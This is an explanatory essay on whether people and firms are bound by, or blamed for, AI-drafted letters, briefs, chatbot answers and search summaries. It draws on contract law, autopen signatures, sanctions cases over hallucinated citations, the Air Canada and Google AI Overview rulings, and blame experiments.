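In the simplest case, the manager reads the letter, overlooks the swapped digits and signs. American lawyers often start from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the case law. Its section 134, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Statute of Frauds*, defines a signature as any symbol that someone makes or adopts with the actual or apparent intention of authenticating a document as their own. Ink is traditional, but initials, a thumbprint, a rubber stamp or a code also count. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on business dealings that the American states have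 enacted, has a similar definition. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *General Definitions*, lets people sign an electronic record by attaching a symbol, sound or process to it with "present intent to authenticate or adopt" it.

Neither definition mentions who wrote the text. In one of the Restatement's examples, a clerk writes out the terms of an oral contract, and one of the parties adds "O.K." and his initials at the top. That party has signed, although the clerk wrote everything else. The definition would apply in the same way if the clerk were a language model. A signature could hardly depend on authorship, since most people who sign a lease or a loan agreement did not write any of it.

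The word "apparent" protects the supplier, who can't know what the manager intended. If she sends the letter with her name where a signature usually goes, he can take it as hers even if she meant to look at it again. But a printed name isn't always enough. In another of the examples, a man sends his terms on a form with his name printed at the top but leaves the signature line at the bottom blank. Without other evidence of what he intended, he has not signed. So the manager would have a better defence if the AI's draft had gone out on the firm's letterhead with the signature line blank.

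Even if the letter is hers, the pump firm may not owe the price it states, because contract law has separate remedies for mistakes. *Not My Doctrine?* (Connell, 2016) compares several of them. If both firms intended €14 and the letter records it wrongly, a court may correct the document, which would reduce the bill from €82,000 to €28,000. The pump firm may also get out of the order if the supplier actually knew that €41 was a mistake. Since the two firms had been discussing €14, he may have trouble denying that he knew. These remedies depend on what the two sides knew and intended, so they would apply equally if the manager had made the typing error herself.

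### Signed unread

The manager might sign without reading. In the leading English case, a café owner signed an order form for a cigarette slot machine without reading it, and the machine did not work. ICLR's *L'Estrange v. F. Graucob, Limited* (1934) records that a clause in small print excluded every warranty the law would otherwise have implied. The court held her to the clause. Lord Justice Scrutton said that, unless there was fraud or misrepresentation, it is "wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not".

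Holding people to what they signed without reading can be harsh when the form is long, but the opposite rule would be hard to apply. The supplier cannot check whether the manager read her own letter. If not reading it released her, she could wait to see whether valve prices rose or fell and then claim she had or hadn't read it, whichever benefited her.

Misrepresentation is an exception. In a later case reproduced by Trans-Lex, a shop assistant told a customer that a form excluded liability for certain risks, such as damage to beads and sequins, when it actually excluded liability for any damage. The judge considered this a misrepresentation, "though a perfectly innocent one". If the supplier had told the manager that the figure in the letter was €14, she could make the same argument. That argument wouldn't help her if her own AI assistant had summarised the letter wrongly, because the misrepresentation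 has to come from the other party or someone acting for it.

An older defence, *non est factum* (Latin for "not my deed"), does not depend on what the other party did. If it succeeds, the document is void, and even innocent people who relied on it cannot enforce it. The defence was first available to people who had not signed at all. Courts later extended it to blind and illiterate people who had signed after someone explained the document to them wrongly, and eventually to a few others. The courts have kept it narrow to protect people who, as Lord Reid put it, "habitually and rightly rely on signatures".

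The House of Lords showed how narrow this exception is in *Gallie v Lee* (1970). Rose Gallie, a 78-year-old widow, wanted to give her house to her nephew. His business associate, Lee, asked her to sign a document, which she couldn't read because she had broken her glasses. When she asked what it was, Lee told her it was the gift to her nephew. The document transferred the house to Lee for £3,000, which he never paid. He then mortgaged it to a building society for £2,000, spent the money on his debts and defaulted.

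The trial judge released Gallie from her signature, but the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords held her to it. The Lords required a fundamental difference between the document she signed and the one she thought she was signing, and found none. According to a digest of the case under its other name, *Saunders v Anglia Building Society*, Lord Wilberforce added that people who sign a document and part with it have a responsibility to take care what they sign, and must prove that they did.

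If Gallie lost, the manager has almost no chance. An order for valves at €41 is the same kind of document as an order at €14, and nothing stopped her from reading it. In a passage that Connell quotes, Lord Reid ruled out the plea for a signer who was "too busy or too lazy" to look. He also generally rejected the excuse that the signer had relied on someone they trusted, and it's hard to see why relying on an AI summary should count for more.

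The plea sometimes succeeds. Estates Gazette reported an appeal involving a man who could not understand English and had relied on the people present when he signed a property transfer. The court accepted that he had acted carefully in his circumstances. Today a person in his position might rely on an AI translation. If the software mistranslated a transfer of his house as something harmless, he would have a much better argument than the manager, but he would still have to show that he had been careful in trusting it.

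An ordinary signer who doesn't read the document mainly risks her own money or her firm's. Some people, such as a lawyer signing court papers or an engineer sealing a drawing, also have a professional duty to check the document.

### Signed by a machine

The manager might object that she never signed the letter, because an assistant or a program added her signature. The US president faces a similar question, since under the Constitution he "shall sign" a bill if he approves it. In *Whether the President May Sign a Bill by Directing That His Signature* (2005), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that he may tell a subordinate to sign for him with an autopen, a machine that reproduces a person's signature. However, he must personally decide to approve the bill.

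They relied on centuries of cases about people signing for one another. In 1701 an English chief justice held that a man could authorise someone else to write his name on a bill of exchange, with the same effect as if he had written it himself. In 1824 illness left the US Treasury secretary unable to write normally, and Attorney General Wirt advised that he could use a stamp. Wirt explained that adopting a signature someone else has written "makes it a man's own". He admitted that a stamp might be easier to forge than handwriting, but thought it was up to lawmakers to ban stamps for that reason. A 1917 opinion allowed an official's engraved signature on bonds if the circumstances made it "his own conscious and deliberate act".

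The decision is hard to prove afterwards. When the department approved mechanical signatures on the commissions of US marshals in 1954, it recommended that, as a precaution, the president sign a memorandum listing by name the people whose commissions the machine would sign. One handwritten signature could then cover a whole batch. The pump firm's manager could similarly sign a list of orders and prices each evening before the software sends the letters.

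Blackman (2011), in *In sum, the President's use of the auto-pen*, quotes an article that disputes the 2005 conclusion, arguing that it is unconstitutional for anyone, human or machine, to sign a bill for the president outside his presence. The government lawyers had considered the old cases that required the signer to be present, but thought the requirement was meant to give people control over what others did in their name, and that a specific instruction could do the same. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Does "Sign" Mean?* described at the time President Obama's plan to use the procedure for a bill while he was abroad.

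Some statutes answer this question expressly for ordinary commercial documents. Arizona's rule for cheques and similar instruments, in the Arizona Legislature's *Signature*, allows people to sign "by means of a device or machine" and also lets them use a trade or assumed name. Under such a rule, a firm couldn't escape responsibility merely because its software had signed as "Purchasing Assistant" instead of using the manager's name.

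### The dispute over Biden's autopen

Who decided became a political fight after Joe Biden left office, because his aides had used an autopen to sign many of his pardons and commutations. In December 2025, Donald Trump declared the orders Biden had signed by autopen invalid. In *How Bulletproof Are Joe Biden's Pardons?*, an opinion piece hostile to Biden, Green (2026) explains that Trump objected to the lack of evidence, such as recordings, decision logs or affidavits, that Biden had ordered them. Biden has said that he made the decisions himself.

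By June 2026 the declaration had achieved little. Green complained that the authorities had re-arrested none of the people Biden released and that no court had decided the matter. According to *Trump Just Said What He Will Do About Biden's Autopen Pardon* (Charles, 2026), Trump still doubted the use of the autopen in July but said he would not challenge the pardon of Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist. Internal emails reported in August in *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) showed Justice Department officials struggling to interpret and correct decisions that had bypassed the office that normally reviews them.

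The emails suggest haste and poor paperwork, but they don't show that somebody else made the decisions, because a president can grant clemency without consulting that office. The Constitution doesn't require a president to sign pardons, so the 2005 opinion on bills doesn't directly settle the dispute. Its distinction between signing and deciding is still useful, because the dispute is about who decided.

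An autopen signature is very weak evidence that a pardon was unauthorised. Suppose a president personally decided 95 of 100 pardons and aides added the other 5 without permission. If the machine signed all 5 of those and 90 of the 95 genuine ones, then 5 of the 95 machine-signed pardons are unauthorised. Learning that the machine signed a particular pardon raises the chance that it is unauthorised from 5% to about 5.3%. The signature would be stronger evidence if the president normally signed by hand and the machine signed only a few unusual pardons.

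A handwritten signature is better evidence of what the president wanted, since it at least shows that he had the document in front of him. Green emphasizes that Biden signed the pardon of his son Hunter by hand. That is good evidence that he wanted that pardon, but weak evidence that he wanted the others if his staff routinely used the machine for them. An AI-authorship mark has the same weakness. If the pump firm's AI drafts nearly every letter, the supplier can learn almost nothing from a mark on this one about whether the manager approved it.

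### Sent while nobody was looking

In the last version of the story, the software drafts the letter and sends it overnight. Nobody reads it or decides on this particular order. If the president's rule applied, the letter would not be the firm's. But a president's approval of a bill is unusual because he cannot delegate it, whereas a business can let someone else both decide what to buy and sign for it.

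In an example from the Restatement, a man has a stock of letters printed that end with "Yours very truly" and his name. With his authority, a clerk adds the terms of an offer to one and sends it. The printed name is the man's signature, even though he had it printed before the offer existed. The manager who set up the software has done much the same, except that a program, unlike a clerk, is not a person to whom she can give authority.

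American lawmakers dealt with that difference long before language models. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that nearly every state has since enacted, calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent" but treats it as a tool of whoever uses it. Under section 14, two firms' programs can make a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms, and a program can also make one with a person, such as the supplier's clerk.

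The supplier still has to connect the letter to the pump firm. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person, which includes a company, if the record was that person's act. The supplier can prove this in any way, for instance by showing that the order came through a login only the pump firm could use. The drafters' comments give the example of a computer programmed to order goods when stock reaches a certain level. Its orders are the acts of the business that uses it. The manager's proof that she was asleep therefore doesn't help, because the order can be the firm's act even if she was asleep when it was sent.

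Section 10 deals with errors, but it mostly protects people who are dealing with someone else's automated system. Suppose a clerk at the supplier types the wrong quantity into the pump firm's automated ordering system, which gives him no chance to correct it. He can avoid being bound by the mistake if he reports it promptly, returns what he received and has not benefited from it. The section gives no similar protection to a firm whose own software gets a price wrong. If the two firms had agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only the supplier had ignored it, the pump firm might be able to avoid the €41. Otherwise it has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, as it would if the manager had signed.

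The pump firm could argue that this is unfair when the software is AI. A stock program from 1999 followed rules that somebody had written, but nobody at the firm chose €41 or wrote a rule that produced it. This is a reasonable point about blame but a weaker reason to make the supplier pay. The firm chose the software and could have tested it, capped the price or required approval for large orders, while the supplier could do none of these things.

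In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. It attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But the supplier cannot rely on the order if both the pump firm could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew or should have known that the firm did not expect it. After a discussion about €14, the firm might well meet the second condition. It would have more trouble proving that the error was unforeseeable, because businesses know that AI systems sometimes get numbers wrong.

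Even if the letter was not binding when the software sent it, the firm can make the order its own later. Lawyers call this ratification when someone approves an act that another person did in their name without authority. They normally have to know the important facts first. If the warehouse staff merely unload the 2,000 valves, the firm has probably not approved the price. If the manager sees €41 on the invoice and then has the valves fitted into pumps, a denial of adoption will be very hard to maintain. (Courts developed ratification for human agents, so they might prefer to say that the firm had adopted the letter or accepted the goods on those terms.)

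### Where a mark could matter

The label "Drafted with AI assistance" only describes what produced the words, so in any version of the story, it does not help the manager deny having adopted them. A label with different wording could matter more.

A mark could bear on intent. If the letter had said "Automatically generated draft, not an order until a manager confirms it", the supplier could not reasonably have thought that the firm meant to commit itself. This is mainly because of the words about confirmation, which would be just as effective on a draft by a human trainee.

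A mark could also limit authority. Suppose the letter identifies the sender as the pump firm's AI purchasing agent, with permission to place orders of up to €30,000. At €14 a valve, the order comes to €28,000, which is within the limit, but at €41 it comes to €82,000. The supplier would then have clear notice that the agent had no permission to place the larger order. If the firm had set the same limit in its software without telling anyone, the supplier could reasonably have assumed that the order was good. He would also have a strong reply if the firm had previously paid for orders above its limit.

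Finally, a mark could help either side in the argument about mistake. A footer that reads "AI-generated, may contain errors" gives the supplier a reason to query an odd price, which under the 2024 model law would support the firm's claim that he should have known something was wrong. But the footer would also be evidence that the firm expected errors and sent the letter anyway. And if it appears on every letter the firm sends, including hundreds of correct orders that the firm paid for, a court may well decide that the supplier had no particular reason to doubt this one.

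## Do courts accept "the AI wrote it" as a defence?

Suppose the pump firm's manager admits that the valve letter was hers but now denies fault, saying she approved it but the AI got the price wrong. That defence hardly affects what the firm owes for the valves. It matters more when a judge has to decide whether to punish someone for a false statement, or whether someone else was entitled to believe it.

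The largest group of decisions on this excuse involves lawyers who filed briefs citing cases an AI had invented. By May 2026, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 1,000 court decisions on such "hallucinations".

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

In American federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Harboring No Hallucinations* that by signing, the lawyer certifies that the legal arguments are warranted by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. Since 1983 the lawyer has also had to make a "reasonable inquiry" before signing. A lawyer who signs a brief therefore also states that somebody has checked it, whereas the manager's signature only made the letter hers.

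The first well-known test was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. An airline argued that an injured passenger had sued too late, and his lawyers replied with a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer had done the research and another had signed the brief without checking it. When the judge asked for copies of the decisions, they produced excerpts that named real judges. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that a fake opinion is not "existing law". He accepted that lawyers may use AI, but faulted these lawyers for defending the decisions after they had reason to doubt them.

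Three years later, a federal appeals court held a lawyer responsible for false citations without needing to know whether AI had produced them. In *Parnell v. Florida Department of Corrections*, which the Eleventh Circuit decided in July 2026, the lawyer's reply brief cited two nonexistent opinions and included at least five invented quotations. He withdrew the errors but never explained where they came from. The judges suspected AI, but held that by signing the brief he vouched for the law in it, whether he had written it himself, relied on a non-lawyer or used "a notoriously unreliable generative AI platform". They ordered him to pay the other side's legal fees for the motion about the errors and referred him to a disciplinary committee.

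On the same day, another panel of that court dealt with a lawyer who had cited at least eight invented cases in his brief. He then tried to withdraw eight different cases, which were also invented and weren't in the brief. Judge Grant (2026), in *Akerlund v. Atlas Air*, faulted him for signing his name to such briefs "not once but twice".

### Blaming a tool or a colleague

Courts generally do not excuse lawyers who blame the software. A California federal judge, whom Rodriguez quotes, wrote that a lawyer's responsibility "is not diminished in the least when the machine goes rogue". The lawyer in *Flowz Digital v. Dalal* (2025) had a stronger argument than most, because he had used Lexis+ AI, a product from a major legal research company, and said that he had trusted it in good faith. The judge replied that this was "no excuse" and pointed out that the company had told users to check any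 citation that came without a link. That warning weakened the lawyer's position because he could not claim to have been uninformed.

At least one lawyer has avoided sanctions by blaming a colleague. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, gave his own lawyer three cases that turned out not to exist. The lawyer put them in a motion because he thought another attorney he respected had found them. The judge called this extreme carelessness but imposed no sanction. Judges in that part of the country must find bad faith before they punish a lawyer under Rule 11 on their own initiative, and this lawyer had made an honest mistake.

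The lawyer who relied on a colleague escaped because of what he believed, so someone who honestly trusted an AI could try the same argument before the same judges. But such a belief gets harder to credit each year. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote that if ignorance of the risks was ever an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". Most federal appeals courts that have considered the point don't require bad faith anyway. They ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done, which includes looking up the cases.

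### Why the penalties vary so much

Courts agree far more about who is responsible than about the penalty. Rodriguez found Rule 11 fines ranging from $250 to $7,500. Rodriguez also reports that a lawyer in four related cases had to pay $85,567.75 towards the other side's costs, while a California judge who found three non-existent citations only issued a warning. A federal judge in Alabama imposed about $55,000 in sanctions, partly over invented citations, and recommended that the lawyer "be found incompetent to practice law", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026).

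The rules explain some of this. Under Rule 11, a judge can make a lawyer pay the opponent's fees only if the opponent asks for sanctions, and in most AI cases the judge raises the problem. Any fine then goes to the court and must be no larger than necessary to deter others. Rodriguez argues that the fines are too small to do that, and a hypothetical example shows why he may be right. Suppose checking a brief takes five hours that the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 an hour, so checking costs her $1,500. If one unchecked brief in ten contains an invented case, and judges catch every one, a $2,500 fine costs her an average of $250 per unchecked brief. A lawyer who thinks only about fines will not check, although one who also thinks about her licence and her clients probably will.

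When the lawyer who signed a filing is at fault, the client can lose more than the lawyer does. *Alabama Justices Toss Case Over Atty's AI-Hallucinated Briefs* (Berg, 2026) reports that the Alabama Supreme Court threw out an entire appeal in April 2026 because of a lawyer's inaccurate citations.

### Does admitting AI use help?

Honesty afterwards does seem to reduce the penalty. In the *Fletcher* case, a lawyer's brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. When the judges asked for an explanation, she said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. She admitted using AI only when asked directly, and then said it had merely helped organise her arguments. The judges believed neither account and fined her $2,500. Elrod wrote that the sanction would probably have been lighter if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In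 Georgia, a lawyer who had initially denied using AI had to pay $8,000, according to Mealey's *Judge Imposes $8,000 Sanction Against Attorney For Use Of AI* (2026).

Under Rule 11, an opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to correct or withdraw the filing. If she does so in time, she avoids those sanctions. Rodriguez wants to abolish this protection for filings that cite invented cases, because the opponent has already spent money uncovering them.

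None of this shows that a mark on the brief would have helped. The lawyers in *Mata*, *Fletcher* and *Parnell* had not told the court about AI when they filed, so the judges were reacting to their behaviour once the errors came out. A lawyer who had written "prepared with AI" on page one could say that she had hidden nothing, but the judge could still ask why she had not checked the work of a tool she obviously knew she was using. On the reasoning in *Parnell*, the note would be no defence to the violation. At most, it might reduce the penalty by making her look more honest.

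### Orders to disclose

Some judges have nonetheless required lawyers to disclose AI use. In 2023 Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania ordered lawyers who had used AI in preparing a filing to say so and to certify that they had verified every citation. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas required lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked whatever it drafted.

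The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, proposed a similar rule. It received 13 comments, many arguing that lawyers already had a duty to file accurate briefs. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder of that duty on its website. Elrod recounts this in her *Fletcher* opinion and complains that the problem is getting worse. The reminder didn't stop the lawyer in that case, though it's hard to say whether a certificate would have.

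The case for these orders is that they act earlier than a fine. The legal scholar Raymond Brescia, whose work Rodriguez discusses, sees disclosure rules as a useful complement to sanctions. A lawyer who must fill in a certificate gets a last reminder to look up the cases, and a judge who reads it knows to look closely. However, as with the mark on nearly every letter from the pump firm, the certificate becomes less useful to the judge as AI use spreads. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI for at least one purpose at work.

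The more useful part of Baylson's order is therefore the certificate that someone verified the citations, which is a sign-off rather than a mark. Florida's Supreme Court adopted only that part in May 2026. Under its amended rule, as the Eleventh Circuit describes it, whoever signs a filing represents that every legal authority in it exists and is accurately cited. The rule applies whether a lawyer misremembered a case or an AI invented it, so a judge can enforce it without finding out which happened.

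### Air Canada's chatbot

A company usually doesn't sign what its AI tells the public, so it can more easily argue that the words aren't its own. Air Canada made this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. But a page linked from the chatbot's answer explained that the airline did not allow applications after the trip.

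Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded the customer, Moffatt, about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

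The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small. But Moffatt knew he was talking to a chatbot, and that didn't help the airline's defence.

### Making content one's own in Germany

Google faced a harder case in Munich over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. In LG München I (2026), someone had searched for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of dishonest practices such as luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. It also wrongly linked the publisher to dubious companies. Its first source was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher. On 28 May 2026 the court issued an interim injunction against most of these claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

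Under German law, the operator of a search engine that only helps people find other people's pages normally has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. It loses this protection if it makes the content its own (*Zu-eigen-Machen*). The test is whether a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, would think the operator had visibly taken responsibility for the content. This protects people who have to rely on appearances, as does the rule that a signature can bind someone who only appeared to intend it. Courts are supposed to be cautious about finding that an operator has adopted what others wrote.

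The Munich judges went further and treated the overview as Google's own statement from the start. The overview answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and gave advice. Above all, it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, so Google could not have been passing on someone else's content. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could have compared the overview with the sources. The judges also worried that the publisher would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had never made the accusations.

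Google replied that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Vetrugno writes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court answered that the overview carried no visible warning of unreliability. This is accurate, but readers could wrongly infer that the overview had no AI label. According to the judgment, it appeared under the words "Übersicht mit KI" ("overview with AI"), and users could click three dots for more information about the source. The judges did not regard any of this as a warning that the text might be wrong. They added that if everyone had to treat the overviews as unreliable and check each link, the feature would lose much of its value.

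The AI's role even counted against Google. Some of the accusations were opinions, which German law protects strongly. The judges gave these opinions less weight because they came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's convictions.

Proving that it had been careful would not have helped Google, because this kind of injunction does not depend on fault. It orders a company to stop, not to pay for past harm. The judges did not decide whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained, because the publisher had complained. Eight days after the publisher's lawyers wrote to Google, a search still produced a similar text.

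### The Berlin decision

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court decided in Google's favour. A perfume company had objected to AI answers that named its brands and listed cheaper imitations, with links to the sellers. In LG Berlin II (2026), the judges found no trademark infringement. A company can infringe a trademark only if it controls the use of the mark and makes it part of its own commercial communication. The judges thought Google did neither, and had only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content.

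The two results are compatible. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) points out that the Berlin answers largely stayed within what the search results contained, while the Munich overview included invented information. The legal questions also differed, since a person could believe that Google made a false accusation without believing that it was advertising perfume.

The judges' views on control are harder to reconcile. The Munich court thought only Google could influence what the AI produced, while the Berlin court thought Google did not steer the content. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* finds the Berlin view doubtful, since Google chooses the model, its settings and how the answers appear. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers the Berlin view, partly because treating every answer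 as the provider's own could make providers remove too much. Both views are partly right. Google doesn't choose the individual sentences, but it runs the system and can check its output, which seems reason enough to make it stop repeating a falsehood after a complaint.

Higher courts may settle the matter. In June, Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Vetrugno also describes a May 2026 decision from Hamm that reached a similar result under unfair-competition law. The judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases.

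### When a warning works

In May 2025, a judge in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case brought by the radio host Mark Walters. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely described it as accusing Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group.

The judge gave significant weight to warnings. OpenAI told users that ChatGPT could produce false information, and in this conversation ChatGPT had also responded that it could not open the link to the lawsuit. The journalist knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and he found out within about an hour and a half that the story was untrue. The judge concluded that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact.

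OpenAI would probably have won even without the warnings. The judge also found no evidence that the company had been negligent, let alone met the stricter test for defaming a public figure. Walters had suffered no damage, because the only reader did not believe the story. He had never asked OpenAI for a correction, whereas the Munich publisher had complained to Google. This ruling from a single trial court is therefore modest evidence that warnings protect companies.

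Still, it points to a distinction that fits the other cases. A notice that an AI produced the text rarely shifts fault, because people can reasonably expect a company to stand behind what it publishes, whatever tools it used. But a warning that the text may be wrong can change what readers may reasonably believe.

Suppose the pump firm's website has a chatbot, and it wrongly tells a farmer that a certain pump is safe for drinking water. If the page is headed "AI assistant", the farmer is in much the same position as Moffatt and can reasonably rely on the answer. If a line directly above the answer also reads "This assistant makes mistakes about safety. Check the data sheet before you buy", a farmer who ignores it will have more trouble showing that his reliance was reasonable. A vague sentence in the website's terms of use would help the firm much less, since few customers would see it.

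Even a clear warning has limits. It is also evidence that the firm expected errors, as a footer on the valve letter would be. And it does less to protect people who never saw it, such as the Munich publisher, which was not a reader of the overview and whose loss depended on what thousands of strangers believed. If Google had printed "this may be wrong" above the accusation, some of those strangers would still have bought their magazines elsewhere. The Munich judges might well have issued the same injunction, since they held that a speaker normally remains liable for a statement even if readers could have disproved it.

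A warning is also of little use to someone whose job is to vouch for the text. If a lawyer warned at the top of her brief that some of the cases might not exist, the judge would be on notice, but the lawyer's signature would still certify that she had made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Doctors face the same problem when they add disclaimers to notes written by software.

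## Whom do observers blame when a person and an AI err together?

After the €41 letter, the pump firm's manager will be judged by her boss, her colleagues and the supplier as well as by courts. Unlike courts, they don't have to follow any rule about what her signature certifies. They might go easy on her because an AI drafted the letter, or think worse of her for trusting the AI.

Researchers have found both reactions in experiments. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compare the person with different alternatives.

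### Too little blame or too much

Many philosophers worry that nobody will be to blame when a machine learns from experience and then does harm that its makers and users could neither predict nor prevent. It seems unfair to blame the makers and users, and it makes little sense to blame the machine. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) discusses Robert Sparrow's example of an autonomous aircraft that chooses to bomb soldiers who are surrendering. Other philosophers deny that there is a gap, arguing, for instance, that whoever sent the aircraft was supposed to supervise it.

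People may want to punish someone even when nobody deserves blame, a mismatch the philosopher John Danaher called a retribution gap. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) recounts that after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death.

The opposite worry is that too much blame falls on the nearest person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system. The manager could become one if the firm made her the "supervisor" of software that sends four hundred letters a night. If a letter contains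 a wrong price, the firm can discipline her and leave the software unchanged.

### When nobody knows who made the mistake

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people blame the human. Its four online experiments had 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with one teammate, either an AI system or a second employee. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, but the story never revealed which member had caused it. They rated on sliders from 0 to 100 how much of the responsibility belonged to the first employee. In some versions, they imagined being that employee.

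| Whom participants judged | The team's mistake | Paired with an AI | Paired with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves (study 1) | Discriminatory lending | 48 | 41 |
| An employee (study 2) | Falsified financial information | 65 | 51 |
| An employee (study 2) | Wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 |
| Themselves (study 3) | Loans the clients couldn't afford | 59 | 48 |
| Themselves (study 4) | Discriminatory lending | 56 | 45 |
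| An employee called Jo (study 4) | Discriminatory lending | 64 | 55 |

Participants gave the human 7 to about 14 more points of blame when the partner was an AI. They did this even when judging themselves, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. The seriousness of the mistake made no clear difference.

Nyilasy and colleagues think the cause is perceived autonomy, or how free each team member seems to make choices. People may see an AI as bound by its instructions, and the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden it. In the second study, participants used a slider to rate the employee's autonomy at about 70 when the partner was an AI and 53 when the partner was human. This difference statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect on responsibility. Neither a threat to participants' self-worth from the AI nor the AI's apparent lack of a mind explained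 the result.

The evidence that autonomy explains the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answers. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to vary how much freedom the AI has and see whether participants assign blame differently.

The sliders also make the result hard to interpret because they divide a fixed total. An observer might give each member of an all-human team 50 points of blame. She might give an employee who works with an AI the same 50 points, but give the AI only 30 because blaming software seems a bit silly to her. The employee's share would then be 50 out of 80, or about 63%. That is close to what Nyilasy and colleagues found when participants judged someone else, even though this observer blames the employee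 no more than she would blame a member of the all-human team.

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that splitting the blame evenly would have been rational, since the story gave no reason to suspect either the employee or the AI. But participants may have assumed that monitoring the AI was part of the employee's job. If it was, she had a greater duty to catch mistakes than she would have had with a human colleague, and a larger share of the blame could be fair. She would be in a moral crumple zone only if she was expected to supervise the AI but had no real chance to catch the mistake.

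The findings also warrant caution because all four studies used imaginary cases about bank loans and measured what people said about responsibility, not whom they would discipline or sue. The researchers also did not preregister the studies by publicly committing to their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because the effect appeared in all four studies.

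### When the machine takes some of the blame

Earlier experiments found some signs that a machine can shield a person from blame. In 2019, Feier and colleagues had 149 people solve puzzles in a German laboratory. Each then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. The agent was another human for some, and for the rest an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose pay was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and chose an amount for each possible outcome.

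Most people were generous, and even decision-makers who failed got a bonus on average. In the machine group, those whose own answers failed got €0.85 and those who had relied on a failing algorithm got €1.30, a statistically significant difference. In the human group, those whose own answers failed got €0.73 and those who had relied on another person who failed got €0.83, which was not a significant difference.

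This suggests that people who give a task to a machine that fails are treated more leniently than people who fail at it themselves. It is weaker evidence that a machine protects people from blame better than a human helper does. The researchers didn't test the difference between €1.30 and €0.83, which could easily be due to chance with groups this small and answers this varied.

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, studied AI that only gives warnings. They had 746 people separately rate the responsibility of a driver and an AI assistant, which was either on or off, on a 200-point scale. When the car crashed, having the assistant on lowered the driver's responsibility rating by 28 points and raised the assistant's by 47, but the driver's was still 68 points higher. When the driver avoided the crash, people gave the assistant about as much credit as they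 gave the driver.

The researchers then removed the AI label from the crash stories, so that 194 new participants read about an ordinary warning device. Participants did not hold the device more responsible when it was on. The driver's responsibility rating still fell by 17 points when the device was on, although the main statistical test could not rule out chance. So calling the device "AI" led participants to give it some of the blame, but it isn't clear that the label did much to reduce the driver's.

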